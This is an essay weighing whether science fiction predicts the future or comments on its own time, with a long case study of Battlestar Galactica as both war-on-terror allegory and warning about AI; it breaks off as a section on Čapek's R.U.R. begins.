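# Science fiction as commentary on the present, and its use in public thinking about AI

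## The claim that science fiction describes the present

Science fiction is set in a world that differs from the author's own because of an invention or discovery, which the author usually presents as possible and not as magic. Thinking machines have been a standard subject of the genre for about a century. Many people who have never read a technical paper on artificial intelligence (AI) know *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war against its makers, or *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which machines that humans built come back to destroy them. When they hear that AI may be dangerous, much of what they picture comes from these stories.

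Many science fiction writers, and several of the critics who founded its academic study, hold that science fiction is mainly about the concerns of the time in which people make it, and not about the future at all. This may be called the reflection view. The opposing, predictive view is that science fiction forecasts what will happen, or at least tries to. The disagreement matters to anyone who uses films to think about AI. If the reflection view is right, a viewer who takes *The Terminator* as a warning about the 2040s may have misread a film about the 1980s.

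### Le Guin's mice

In *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness* (1976), written for a new edition of her 1969 novel, the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin argued that science fiction reflects the present. The novel is set on an icy planet, Gethen, whose people have no fixed sex. They come into heat for a few days each month, and the rest of the time sex plays no part in how they treat one another. Genly Ai, an envoy from outside, struggles to understand them. Le Guin did not intend the novel as a forecast about human biology or as a proposal.

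She begins with the account of the genre that she wants to reject. On that account the writer takes "a trend or phenomenon of the here-and-now", intensifies it for dramatic effect and extends it into the future. This is extrapolation. Le Guin compares it to the work of a scientist who feeds mice large doses of a concentrated food additive in order to learn what small doses will do to people over many years. The mice almost always get cancer. Extrapolated futures come out much the same, she says, somewhere between the slow extinction of liberty and the extinction of all life on Earth. She adds that the Club of Rome generally arrives there too. (The Club was a group of scholars and industrialists; its 1972 report, *The Limits to Growth*, used a computer model to warn of collapse if economic and population growth went on unchecked.)

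Le Guin's joke makes a serious point about method. A writer who increases one quantity and holds everything else still has nearly settled the ending in advance, by leaving out the changes that would counteract it in life. But the comparison with toxicology proves less than Le Guin wants. Toxicologists give mice large doses because the results carry some information about small ones. It is difficult to infer from mice to humans and from large doses to small ones, and toxicologists use evidence to argue about those inferences. An extrapolated story might inform its readers in the same limited way. Le Guin has given a good reason not to read the catastrophe at the end as a forecast, but that doesn't suggest the writer got the direction of the trend wrong.

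Le Guin describes science fiction as a thought experiment. Mary Shelley supposes that a young doctor creates a human being in his laboratory, Philip K. Dick supposes that the Allies lost the Second World War, and each follows what happens. Le Guin takes the term from physicists such as Erwin Schrödinger, who imagined a cat in a box to show something odd about quantum theory, not to make a prediction. She writes that the purpose of such an experiment is to describe the present world. In her words, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She is observing that people are already androgynous at certain odd moments, not predicting that they will be in a thousand years. She leaves forecasting to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists, because novelists can report only what they have seen and heard in their own time. She calls the future in fiction a metaphor but declines to say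 for what, because if she could have said it without the metaphor, she would not have written the novel.

The American critic Fredric Jameson had already observed, in *World Reduction in Le Guin* (1975), that Le Guin created Gethen by taking things away from the familiar world, a technique he calls "world reduction". Gethen has no permanent sexes, no other mammals, no insects that live in colonies and, so far, no organised war. Extrapolation, by contrast, adds to what already exists. Frederik Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth, in *The Space Merchants*, spread the salesmanship of 1952 over a planet, and John Brunner, in *The Sheep Look Up*, speeded up pollution that was already under way. Jameson's observation supports Le Guin's account of Gethen, because nobody expects the Earth to lose its mammals and its sexes together. The removals make sense as part of an experiment, in which a factor is taken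 out to see how much of ordinary life depended on it.

Le Guin's account is therefore good evidence about this one novel, but much weaker evidence about the genre as a whole. She wavers on whether science fiction predicts, granting that extrapolation "is an element in science fiction" and then, a few paragraphs later, denying that any of it predicts. She also tells her readers to distrust everything she says. When she complains that a troubled society uses its artists as prophets, she concedes that people do use stories in this way. An author's denial cannot stop them, and does not by itself show that they are always mistaken.

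### Estrangement, distortion and the failure to imagine

Darko Suvin (2014) gave the idea a stricter form in *Estrangement and Cognition*. The chapter grew out of a 1968 lecture, appeared in his 1979 book *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction*, and was reprinted in 2014 with a new postscript. Suvin defines science fiction as the literature of cognitive estrangement. By his definition, a work is science fiction if and only if it contains both estrangement and cognition and the two interact.

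Suvin takes the idea of estrangement largely from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who wanted audiences to recognise a thing on stage but find it unfamiliar. Brecht's model was Galileo, who looked at a swinging chandelier as if he had not expected it to swing, and so discovered the rule that governed its motion. Cognition means that the writer reasons out the strange thing. A flying carpet is strange too, but the teller of a folktale posits another world in which some carpets fly, without pretending that one could fly under gravity. The science fiction writer introduces what Suvin calls a novum, a new thing or condition, and works through its consequences as though it were fact.

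Suvin told an adult class in Montreal in 1973 that the strange things in a story should "boomerang back" and help readers understand their own present, which is hard to see because they are so close to it (*On Ursula K. Le Guin*). In Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Genly Ai, Earth's ambassador to the Gethenians, stands in for the reader. He blunders because he relies on norms that the reader shares, so the reader sees those norms fail.

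Suvin is dismissive of "technological prognostication". He admits that the genre practised it at various times (in Jules Verne, in the United States of the 1920s and 1930s, in the Soviet Union under Stalin) but ranks the novel built around one new machine as a lower stage of its development. He still thinks science fiction does more than mirror reality, since cognition in his sense involves "not only a reflecting of but also on reality". He credits twentieth-century science fiction with diagnosis, warning and, above all, "a mapping of possible alternatives", some of which could become real.

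This definition has two limits. First, it is partly a judgement of quality. In the Montreal talk Suvin called 90 percent of science fiction novels worthless, so the definition describes the genre at its best and may not apply to the average film about robots. Second, as Suvin admits in the 2014 postscript, what counts as cognition depends on a set of values, which in his case means the standpoint of the exploited classes. He also admits that he wrote in the 1960s as if history were flowing towards socialism. Critics with different values will disagree about whether a given story of machine revolt yields any knowledge, and the definition gives no way to settle the disagreement.

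Samuel R. Delany, a novelist and theorist of the genre, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people read. He writes that science fiction "uses the future as a narrative convention to present significant distortions of the present," a line T. S. Miller quotes in a review for Strange Horizons. Kathleen Spencer explains in *Vintage Delany* that the purpose of the distortion is to set up a dialogue with the reader's here and now. Le Guin could agree with this much, but she disagrees with Delany's insistence that science fiction "is not a metaphor for the given world."

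Delany (1987) explains his reason most clearly in *The Semiology of Silence*, an interview that he reworked into an essay. His example is the opening of Franz Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, in which Gregor Samsa wakes to find himself a huge beetle. Readers who find it in a volume of great literature ask what the beetle reveals about alienation or about the artist's inner life. If it appears in a paperback with "SF" on its cover, the same readers ask what made the change possible in the world of the story, such as whether someone operated on Samsa during the night or whether he is a creature that has just passed into its next bodily stage. They ask different questions about the same sentence because they bring different reading habits to each kind of book.

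The same goes for a thinking machine. A reader with literary habits asks what the robot stands for, perhaps a worker, a slave or a child, while a reader of the kind Delany describes asks how people built it, who owns it and what else must have changed. Interpreting the robot as a symbol doesn't answer these questions about machines.

Delany's favourite example shows that a statement about the present can include a claim about the future. He reads a phrase from a Larry Niven story, about mining magnets in the asteroid belt of a distant star, as a statement about today's mines: their location, method and organisation will change. He likewise reads faster-than-light spaceships as a claim that physicists will revise Einstein's model as Einstein revised Newton's. Both imply a future in which present arrangements have changed, but they fall far short of forecasts because they give no date or mechanism.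 In another line that Miller quotes, Delany suggests that if science fiction has any use, it is to give people "images for our futures".

Jameson takes this claim furthest in his later essay, *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* (1982), which starts from the historical novel. The Hungarian critic Georg Lukács had argued that Walter Scott's novels appeared just when Europeans were learning to see the past as different from the present. Jameson adds that Verne's first novels appeared as that sense of the past lost its force in the nineteenth century, and that science fiction then began to do for the future what Scott had done for the past.

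Jameson thinks science fiction shows readers their own present rather than the future. In his view, people cannot look at the present directly because it is too vast, too familiar and too thickly covered in media clichés. The writer therefore constructs a mock future from which the reader looks back, "transforming our own present into the determinate past of something yet to come." Seen from the twenty-fifth century, a shopping centre of 1982 becomes a relic of one particular period, which will end like any other. The effect is the same whether the imagined future is cheerful or grim.

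Jameson then goes further, arguing that the genre's deepest vocation is to dramatise "our incapacity to imagine the future". Writers try to imagine something unknown but end up reproducing what they know. One of his examples is the streamlined cities on old murals, which now plainly show the future as it was imagined at one moment in the past. Another is George Orwell's *1984*, where a regime has perfect technical control over its subjects although the suppression of free thought has ruined science. Jameson argues that these two things are incompatible, and treats the contradiction as a trace of the politics that Orwell brought to the book.

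The examples are good, but they do not fully support Jameson's thesis. *1984* is less contradictory than he suggests, since a regime can keep old surveillance equipment running long after its scientists have stopped inventing anything. People can see that the murals failed only by comparing them with the cities that were later built, which means treating them as forecasts that turned out wrong. Many imagined futures have dated badly, which is evidence that imagining the future is hard, but Jameson says that nobody can do it. It is hard to know what he would accept as a counterexample, because a critic can always reinterpret a successful guess as a description of the present.

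### Gernsback, Campbell and the case for prediction

The view that science fiction predicts the future has strong support in the genre's history. Hugo Gernsback, an electrical engineer from Luxembourg, launched *Amazing Stories* in 1926 as the first magazine devoted entirely to the genre. He coined the word "scientifiction", which soon became "science fiction". In his first editorial, he defined it as "a charming romance intermingled with scientific fact and prophetic vision" and gave Verne, H. G. Wells and Edgar Allan Poe as his models. Delany himself sees no reason to date the genre much earlier than this magazine. If he is right, the first stories to carry the name were published by an editor who wanted prophecy. In that case, the claim that science fiction is not about the future is a judgement that later writers reached, partly about which works deserve attention, and cannot be part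 of the term's meaning.

Gernsback also shows how hard the two views are to separate in practice. By 1931, during the Depression, many people blamed unemployment on machines. He objected, and scolded a few science fiction writers who, he thought, should have known better than to present science as a Frankenstein's monster that humanity would one day rise up and destroy. Both sides were talking about the future with the unemployed of 1931 in mind.

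John W. Campbell, who took over the rival magazine *Astounding* in 1937 and edited it for more than thirty years, made the predictive view easier to defend. He argued that a good scientific theory explains what people have already observed and predicts what they have not, and that science fiction should try to do the same for machines and human societies, writing up the results as a story. On this model, a writer must work out honestly and consistently what would follow from a given change, but need not say when it will happen. This puts Campbell closer to Le Guin than their slogans suggest, although he expected the results to apply to a world that might come about, while she expected them to apply to her readers as they already were.

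Jameson also describes, and rejects, a softer defence, that science fiction need not get anything in particular right because it accustoms people to rapid change, so that the next upheaval shocks them less. He answers that his contemporaries no longer believed in the wonder-working automated futures of earlier decades. That was a fair observation about 1982, but it hardly refutes the defence, and it no longer holds up as a claim about audiences in general. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, said in a 2012 lecture that science fiction writers were the first profession to feel the effects of superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives, because they had readers who thought it very likely. Those readers, at least, expected science fiction to be plausible about the future, and a writer who left superhuman AI out of a supposedly realistic future was in trouble with them.

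### Four things a story can do

Much of the disagreement comes from using "about" in several senses. A writer may use a story to predict (state that something will happen), extrapolate (extend a present trend), comment (show readers something in their own world) or run a thought experiment (suppose one thing and work out what follows). Four writers could each use the same plot, in which a city hands its water supply to a computer program, for a different one of these purposes.

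| What the writer does | The invented plot | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | In 2041 the program cuts off a district during a drought. The author's afterword announces that cities will have given up control of their water by then. | 2041 arrives and cities still control their water. |
| Extrapolates | The program begins by setting prices, as software at the utility already does. Next it sets rations, and then it decides who gets a connection. By the end no employee can work the valves by hand. | The trend stops, or something that the author left out pushes back. |
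| Comments | The program is unfailingly polite, never answers a complaint and passes every caller to another office. Readers recognise their present water company. | Present companies do not treat people like this. |
| Runs a thought experiment | The program cannot be wrong about how much water anyone needs. The residents still demand a vote on the ration. | The residents' demand makes no sense once one grants the premise. |

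Different evidence bears on each row. Waiting until 2041 could refute the afterword's claim but would not test the other three. Most works do more than one of these jobs, which makes the jobs easy to confuse. Pohl and Kornbluth's *The Space Merchants* both extrapolates and mocks the advertising of 1952. Le Guin ran a thought experiment and used it to comment on men and women in her own society. A critic who shows that *The Space Merchants* is about 1952 has established what the novel comments on, but only the history of advertising after 1952 can show whether advertising spread as the novel described.

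### A weak claim and a strong one

The reflection view has a weak and a strong version, and its defenders tend to switch between them. The weak version holds that stories reflect the time in which they were written. This is almost certainly true, as it is of nearly everything people make. The Club of Rome's computer model reflected 1972, and Suvin said that his theory of the genre reflected the 1960s. Since the weak version applies to sober forecasts as much as to novels, it gives no reason to trust one and dismiss the other.

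The strong version of the claim is that science fiction stories are only about their own time and use the future as a disguise. Le Guin's slogans express this view, though her concession about extrapolation departs from it. Jameson comes close, but he limits his claim to the "most characteristic" science fiction, which leaves room for exceptions. Suvin, who writes of a map of alternatives, and Delany, who writes of images for our futures, both claim much less. A single author who sincerely extrapolates, for readers who take the result as extrapolation, would disprove the universal claim, and Gernsback and Campbell spent years recruiting such authors. The claim is easier to defend as advice about which reading of a story is worth the effort.

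People who cite the reflection view against worries about AI usually need the strong version but have evidence only for the weak one. They show that a film about a murderous computer drew on the fears of its decade, and infer that it has no bearing on computers. Whether a story with such origins can still be right about the future is a separate question. The strong view can at least be checked, because it implies that critics can trace every element of a story to some concern of its day. In a story about a thinking machine, the machine is the element they are least likely to be able to trace.

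## How Battlestar Galactica turned the war on terror into a war with machines

While *Battlestar Galactica* was still on the air, its makers explained in many interviews which events they had in mind. Few science fiction stories are so well documented in this way, so the series is a good test of the view that science fiction reflects the present. Most of the plot can be traced to the United States in the years after 11 September 2001. The machines are harder to explain this way, and a growing number of commentators have since treated them as the point of the story.

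### The premise

Ronald D. Moore, who had spent much of the 1990s writing for *Star Trek*, and the producer David Eick remade *Battlestar Galactica*, a series Glen Larson had created in 1978. Their version began as a miniseries on the American cable network Sci Fi Channel in December 2003 and ended in March 2009 after four seasons.

The human characters in Battlestar Galactica live on twelve planets, the Twelve Colonies, in a society much like that of the United States. They built intelligent robots, the Cylons, to use as slaves. The Cylons rebelled, and after a war the two sides agreed to a truce and the Cylons disappeared. Forty years later they return without warning and destroy the Colonies with nuclear weapons, killing billions of people. About fifty thousand escape in a fleet of spaceships and set out to find a legendary planet called Earth, with the Cylons in pursuit. The warship that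 protects them, the Galactica, was about to become a museum. Its commander, William Adama, shares power uneasily with Laura Roslin, the secretary of education, who becomes president because everyone ahead of her in the line of succession is dead.

During their absence, the Cylons have learned to make bodies that look human. The bodies come in a few models, each with many identical copies, and some copies live among the colonists without knowing that they are Cylons. The Cylons believe in one God, while the colonists worship many gods.

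Moore kept the killer robots but changed them in two ways. In Larson's series, a race of reptiles built the Cylons, which were metal soldiers with a sweeping red light in place of eyes. In Moore's, humans built them, so the colonists bear some of the blame for the war. Moore also gave the leading Cylons human bodies, so anyone on board might be the enemy.

### From the news to the script

The older series already had the surprise attack and the refugees. Moore complained in the Los Angeles Times' *It's a tough universe* (2006) that the characters in that series survived the killing of billions and then went off to a casino planet. He wanted viewers to believe in the catastrophe, and American viewers in 2003 had recently lived through the September 11 attacks.

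Moore set out his aim in a series bible, the document that tells a show's writers how its world works. He wanted an "allegory for our own society, our own people" that any viewer should recognise at once. Andréolle quotes from a copy dated December 2003 in *Echoes of the “War on Terror” and Post 9-11 Culture* (2013).

The writers gave the colonists American institutions to make the setting recognisable. Three law professors, Solove, Desai and Hoffman, interviewed Moore and Eick in 2008, and Eick told them that free speech and other basic rights in the series were simply transplants. This kept the writers from inventing a law whenever the plot needed one. The fleet has elections, criminal trials and a press corps. In a line the producers cut, a reporter asked whether the survivors would still have to file income tax returns. Moore said the joke pointed to something he wanted the early episodes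 to examine, which was how much of a destroyed society its survivors would try to keep.

The writers also drew on the public mood as they saw it. Moore said they had noticed how readily Americans did what the government asked in the months after the attacks, and wrote the first season to match. Roslin can more or less rule by decree, and a tribunal looking for Cylon infiltrators gets out of control. By the third season Gaius Baltar, a scientist and former president, is on trial for treason, and the characters have begun to ask whether they went too far. Moore said the writers had begun to have the same doubts. They were following a change in public feeling over several years rather than a single headline.

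But Moore said he did not want to write direct allegory because he found it dull. In Salon's *The man behind “Battlestar Galactica”* (2007), he explained that if Roslin is George W. Bush and the Cylons are the enemy, everything in the drama is loaded and obvious from the start. Science fiction let him do what he called scrambling the chess pieces, giving an act such as a suicide bombing to one of the heroes so that it looks different.

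The bible and the interview conflict only if "allegory" means the same thing in both. In a strict allegory, each element of the story stands for one thing in the real world, and Moore rejected that. He still required that viewers recognise the problem, but he changed who faced it.

The first-season episode "Flesh and Bone" takes its dilemma directly from the American debate about torture. A Cylon prisoner called Leoben says that a nuclear bomb is hidden in the fleet, and Kara Thrace, known as Starbuck, has to find out where before it goes off. Thrace is the fleet's best pilot and a favourite with viewers. Adama has warned her to remember that Leoben is a machine, and she has him beaten and held under water. Moore told Solove and colleagues that the writers started from the colonists' belief that nobody can wrong a machine, and wondered whether anyone could hold on to it while the machine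 in front of them screamed and bled. The network's executives could not, and Eick recalled that the early drafts, which drew on the prison at Guantánamo Bay more literally than usual, caused the producers' worst dispute with the network. He and Moore answered the objections by pointing out that the victim was not a person.

People at war often persuade themselves that the enemy is not really human. The episode makes this literally true of Leoben, the prisoner, who is a machine, so viewers can notice themselves relying on the same thought. It also raises the question of whether it is wrong to hurt a machine that behaves as if it suffers, which makes sense even without the comparison to Guantánamo.

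Some apparent references to the news were accidents. In an episode from March 2007, a prosecutor tells Roslin's aide to back off, saying that he serves at the pleasure of the president. Americans were hearing that phrase constantly at the time because the Justice Department under Alberto Gonzales had dismissed a group of federal prosecutors. When Salon's interviewer wondered whether the series had become prophetic, Moore answered that he had filmed the line in October or November, before the scandal, and that it was just the usual expression for people who hold such posts. A critic who knew only the broadcast date would have wrongly traced the line to the scandal. Other matches may also be coincidences, especially if nobody who worked on the series has confirmed them.

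### The heroes become the suicide bombers

Moore took his method furthest in the episodes that opened the third season in October 2006. The colonists, tired of running, have elected Baltar president and settled on a bleak planet they call New Caprica. After a year the Cylons find them. Moore told Solove, Hoffman and Desai in *Battlestar Galactica Interview*, the second half of the law professors' transcript, that two Cylon models, the Sixes and the Sharons, had persuaded the others to attempt a different relationship with humans. So the Cylons impose a military occupation instead of trying to kill everyone again, and Baltar heads a puppet government.

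Colonel Saul Tigh, Adama's deputy, leads the resistance, which sends suicide bombers against the Cylons and the humans who work for them. By now viewers have spent two seasons with these characters and want them to win. Tigh then kills his wife for giving information to the Cylons, although she did it to save him. After the Galactica rescues the settlers, a small tribunal of survivors finds and punishes collaborators, and its members are also characters the audience likes.

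Americans in 2006 mostly saw suicide bombings in Iraq from the soldiers' side. On New Caprica the soldiers are Cylons, who complain among themselves that they have too few troops and resources and that the occupation isn't what they expected. Eick told the Los Angeles Times that viewers ought to enjoy the Cylons' misery, since they are the villains, but might almost wish the humans would calm down.

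Eick called the inspiration from current events very loose and said that the writers talked a lot about the Second World War and Vietnam. In the same interview, Moore added that they had nevertheless written the story in the context of Iraq and that everything going on around them had informed it. He listed Algeria, Vietnam and Iraq as places where occupation did not work, and Japan after 1945 as an exception with particular causes. Producers have a reason to play down such connections. Eick told Solove and colleagues that people tend not to take science fiction seriously, which spares its writers the scrutiny that a realistic drama about the same subjects would attract. He may therefore have understated the influence of current events, but Moore's account is frank enough to show it without relying on Eick's.

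The two sides change places several times over the course of the series.

| Storyline | Whom the Cylons resemble | Whom the colonists resemble |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on the Colonies (2003 miniseries) | The hijackers of September 2001 | Americans after the attacks |
| The interrogation of Leoben (first season) | A prisoner at Guantánamo Bay | His American interrogators |
| The occupation of New Caprica (third season) | The American army in Iraq, or the Germans in wartime France | Insurgents, and the officials who worked for the occupier |

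No single reading of the Cylons fits all three rows. A viewer who decided in 2003 that they were al-Qaeda would have had to abandon the idea by 2006. The only thing Moore never changed is that the Cylons are machines built by humans.

### Echoes of September 2001

Andréolle, a professor of American studies, has compiled the fullest list of parallels with September 11 and the war on terror. In the opening titles, a nuclear blast bursts sideways through a wall of glass while Number Six, a Cylon, shields Baltar with her body. Andréolle compares this to what people inside the World Trade Center must have seen as the planes hit. The crew cover a wall of the ship with pictures of the dead, as New Yorkers did with pictures of the missing. After a Cylon blows himself up on board, the burned survivors look like firefighters. Adama stands over rows of body bags, a sight the Bush administration did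 not let camera crews film. Baltar's trial resembles the military tribunals for detainees. Roslin was forty-third in line for the presidency, Bush was the forty-third president, and both turned to religion.

Some of these parallels are stronger than others. Viewers could hardly miss the memorial wall or the waterboarding, but the number forty-three might be a private joke or might mean nothing. Andréolle also links the identical Cylon copies to reports that Saddam Hussein employed look-alikes, but a writer could use identical copies simply because they suit a story about infiltrators. She compares the Cylon Cavil to Osama bin Laden because Cavil talks others into suicide missions, but she notes that the comparison fits badly because he has no religion and exploits the faith of his fellow Cylons.

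Her larger argument doesn't depend on every item on the list. She thinks the series works against the official story of the war on terror, because viewers come to share the colonists' fear of hidden Cylons and then realise how easily they were led into it. This matches Moore's stated aim. He told Salon that he liked the series best when viewers no longer knew whose side they were on.

However, in David Bassom's official companion to the third season, which Andréolle quotes, Moore said he had been thinking less of 9/11 and the war on terror than of occupations elsewhere, such as those of Vichy France, Vietnam and the West Bank. Andréolle replies that 9/11 had by then absorbed the memory of earlier wars. Bush had reused Franklin Roosevelt's phrase about Pearl Harbor, and the media had taken "Ground Zero" from the vocabulary of the atomic bomb. Her reply is ingenious, but if a reference to any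 war counts as a reference to 9/11, nothing Moore said could count against it. A simpler explanation is that he was talking about New Caprica, the big story of the season the book covers. He himself cited the United States after 2001 as a source for the early tribunals and the torture.

His answer also suggests that writers draw on the past as well as their own time. Moore and Eick understood the occupation of Iraq partly through wars that had ended before either of them had a career. King and Hutnyk go back further in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Gaius Baltar*, using Karl Marx's 1852 essay on how people in a crisis borrow the costumes of the past to read the series as a story about colonialism.

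By the end of the series' run, the political reading had official approval. On 17 March 2009, three days before the final episode, the United Nations and the Sci Fi Channel were to hold a public discussion of the series in the chamber of the Economic and Social Council in New York, moderated by Whoopi Goldberg. The United Nations (2009) announced that Moore, Eick and two of the leading actors, Mary McDonnell (Roslin) and Edward James Olmos (Adama), would sit with UN officials working on human rights, policy planning and children in war. The announcement named four themes: human rights; terrorism; children and armed conflict; and reconciliation and dialogue among civilisations and faiths. UN News' *UN and Battlestar Galactica host discussion of human rights and armed conflict*, published on the day, has nearly the same list, and neither list includes AI. Moore, Eick, the two actors and UN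 representatives later took part in a second event in Hollywood, where, according to ScriptPhD's *Hi-Fi Sci-Fi*, they discussed torture, enemy combatants and race.

This is good evidence of what the makers were happy to discuss in public in 2009, but weaker evidence that the series had nothing to do with AI. The organisers chose themes that mattered to both the United Nations and the series, and AI was hardly on the UN's agenda at the time. Scientists who built robots would have chosen other themes, and some of them had the chance to do so within three months.

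### What the war on terror does not explain

In the miniseries, shortly before the attack, Adama gives a speech at the ceremony to retire his ship. He starts with the expected words about sacrifice and freedom, then stops reading. He says that humans fought the first war to save themselves from extinction without asking why they deserved saving. He says they still murder one another out of greed and jealousy. They created the Cylons, and when the Cylons turned on them, they told themselves it was not their fault. He says that "you cannot play God then wash your hands" of what you have made.

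Andréolle hears this as a comment on leaders who leave later generations to deal with the consequences of their wars. A defender of the reflection view could add that the United States armed Islamist guerrillas in Afghanistan in the 1980s and later faced some of the consequences. Both readings capture Adama's guilt but lose what he says it is for. Creating a new kind of mind, putting it to work as a slave and disowning it when it rebels is different from arming an ally. Adama's speech fits the mood of 2003, but its subject did not come from that mood, since Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein faced much the same charge nearly two centuries earlier.

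The fall of the Colonies also fits poorly with a purely political reading. Baltar has written the fleet's navigation program with help from his lover, Number Six, not knowing that she is a Cylon and has left a backdoor in it. When the Cylons attack, they use the backdoor to switch off one modern warship after another and destroy them as they drift. The Galactica survives because Adama has always refused to let anyone network its computers.

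Andréolle sees the old ship as a symbol of wounded masculinity. She takes the idea from Susan Faludi, a feminist writer who argued that Americans responded to 9/11 by worrying that their men were weak. The navy is about to turn a battleship into a museum for schoolchildren, with the secretary of education watching, and then the ship's outdated technology saves it. Andréolle's reading explains why the ship is old and humiliated, but it doesn't explain the role of computers in everyone else's death.

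A defender of the reflection view has a better answer here. In 2003 two computer worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread around the world within months of each other, so the danger of connecting everything to everything else was itself a concern at the time. But giving this answer means giving up the strong version of the view. A story that reflects a present worry about networked machines is partly about networked machines, and people who worry about them are usually worrying about what will happen next.

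Eick told Solove and colleagues that from his earliest conversations with Moore, the Cylons were to be the next stage of evolution, taking over from humanity because its time had passed. This idea has no obvious counterpart in al-Qaeda or Iraq. Eick compared the plot to *Planet of the Apes*, with humans in the role of the apes who will not go away. When the professors asked which books had influenced the series, neither producer mentioned one about computers or robots. Eick named Machiavelli and a book about the Manson murders, and Moore named works by Henry Kissinger, a history of the early American republic and Neil Sheehan's book on Vietnam. The machines came from older fiction. Moore said that *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film about artificial people who can pass for human, had figured in their discussions from the first day.

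The Cylons are not very convincing as machines. A writer for Strange Horizons calls them "intelligent, feeling machines", and the series concentrates on the feeling. They pray, fall in love and quarrel over policy. Moore said that as the series went on, the writers came to treat them as simply human, with a culture about forty years old. The kind of reader Samuel Delany describes, who wants to know how people built the machine and who owned it, gets few answers. Because the Cylons stood in for human enemies and prisoners in the political story, viewers could learn less from them about how an artificial mind might behave.

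In the 2007 Salon interview, Moore described a planned prequel, *Caprica*, that would show the creation of the Cylons and deal with artificial intelligence. It would be set about two generations before the attack and centre on a family and a company. His plan to explore AI in a separate series suggests that it was not his main subject in *Battlestar Galactica*. *Caprica* aired in 2010 and lasted one season. Critics find current politics even in that series. *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica* (2025), an essay on AI and governance, connects the certainty of the programme's religious terrorists, and the Cylons' belief in objective good and evil, with the moral claims some Americans use to restrict reproductive healthcare and the rights of queer people.

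The final episode of *Battlestar Galactica* ends in present-day New York, 150,000 years after the rest of the story. The Young Folks notes that the last characters on screen are angelic versions of Number Six and Baltar. They walk through the crowd, compare the city with the civilisations that fell before it, and wonder whether it all has to happen again. The episode then shows pictures of real robots from the 2000s.

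Viewers don't have to work out what the robots stand for. The footage lasts only about a minute, in a series with four seasons of elections, trials and bombings, and it doesn't explain how a dancing toy might lead to a Cylon. But it matches Adama's speech at the start of the series. Anyone who thinks *Battlestar Galactica* is only about the war on terror has to treat both the speech and the footage as incidental.

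### The series as a warning about AI

Roboticists took the Cylons literally, though they did not expect a revolt. Hod Lipson designs machines by simulated evolution. A computer joins bars, motors and artificial nerve cells at random, copies whatever moves best with small changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations until something can walk or crawl. In June 2009 he was due to join McDonnell and Michael Hogan, who played Tigh, in the World Science Festival discussion "Cyborgs on the Horizon" in New York. He told the fan site Galactica Sitrep, in *Evolutionary Robotics and Battlestar Galactica* (2009), that the way the Cylons improved themselves was very similar to what he saw in his laboratory. He also said that one concern about his method was that engineers lose a little control over what they get.

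Still, Lipson did not expect an uprising. He thought that as machines became more intelligent, they would also become more compassionate and more prone to doubt and disagreement, as humans are compared with other animals. He praised the series for showing Cylons who argue among themselves. The comparison with animals is weak evidence for such a broad prediction, and the series does not support it either, because its Cylons feel compassion and doubt but still kill billions of people.

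Malcolm MacIver, an engineer and neuroscientist at Northwestern University, was the science adviser on *Caprica*. In *Malcolm MacIver on War with the Cylons* (2010), he wrote that nobody was close to building a sentient robot, but he worried about the military robots already in use. The American military had used almost no unmanned robots in 2001 and had more than ten thousand by the time he wrote. Humans still made the final decision to kill, but they relied more and more on information that machines had processed, and MacIver expected machines to take over such decisions in time. He wanted people to settle beforehand who would be responsible when a machine killed an innocent person, and how people should treat sufficiently advanced machines.

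MacIver's essay brings together the two readings of the series. The drones he was concerned about were hunting the Taliban and al-Qaeda. By 2010 people were fighting the war on terror partly with machines, so a critic did not have to choose between the two subjects as firmly as the United Nations had.

For the tenth anniversary of the miniseries, in December 2013, a writer for Slate wrote that the show's dilemmas about a secretive security state were as timely as they had been under Bush, but that the long-term risk from intelligent machines was "even more relevant today than it was in 2003." A year later the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. A post about his warning on the sceptics' website The NESS (2014) listed *Battlestar Galactica* with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as stories in which thinking machines threaten humanity.

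The actors have since made stronger claims. Tricia Helfer, who played Number Six, said "We did warn against AI while we were shooting it" in Fox News' *‘Battlestar Galactica’ star says show's AI warnings more timely* (2025), though she thought humanoid Cylons were still a little way off. Olmos said that Elon Musk was creating them, according to Popverse's *Battlestar Galactica's Cylons are being created now by Elon Musk* (2025).

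Helfer is partly right. Adama's speech is a warning to people who create thinking machines, and she was in the cast when Olmos delivered it. But in the interviews Moore and Eick gave between 2006 and 2008, they talked mostly about occupation, torture and the rule of law. When they discussed the Cylons, they were interested in what makes someone a person. They did not say they were trying to warn anyone about AI research. Fox News (2025) placed Helfer's remarks first in that week's newsletter on artificial intelligence, where the editors had reason to feature comments about AI but not an actor's memories of the Iraq war.

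In May 2026 the series moved to a new streaming service, and Salon's senior culture critic recommended it under the headline *“Battlestar Galactica” had Cylons — We have AI* (2026). Despite the headline, much of the article concerns al-Qaeda, the American war with Iran and an episode in which Roslin bans abortion because humanity is close to extinction. The critic compares AI to the Cylons who pass for human, because people can no longer easily tell what is real on their screens. In 2003 the same hidden Cylons had called to mind terrorist sleeper cells.

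Moore wanted viewers to bring their own point of view to the series. In an interview with the website Crave Online, part of which Adam Nash reprinted on his blog, he said that some viewers detected a liberal bias and others a pro-military one, and that this was how it was supposed to work. Political readings continue: *I Have Watched Battlestar Galactica Every Year for Nineteen Years*, in The Walrus, reports that the series has lately been a lesson about genocide. A few articles and interviews cannot show how most viewers understand the series, but they do show that reading it as a warning about AI has not replaced the political readings.

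The series supports some AI readings better than others. Moore had already put on screen in 2003 the ideas that people should answer for what they create and that they should keep some ships off the network. A viewer in 2026 who takes it as a story about fake videos is adding something that isn't in the series.

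## What other stories about thinking machines were about

The makers of *Battlestar Galactica* took most of their plot from the politics of their day and their machines from older fiction. That division may not hold for other stories. Five of the best known, made between 1920 and 2014, are about a robot factory, two military computers, a voyage to Jupiter and a technology company. It is easy to name a worry of the time behind each, but harder to say how much of the machine's behaviour that worry explains.

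### Labour and the robot factory

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a company makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh and sells them all over the world. The workers rise up and kill every human except one. Čapek called them robots, a word his brother Josef suggested, from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords.

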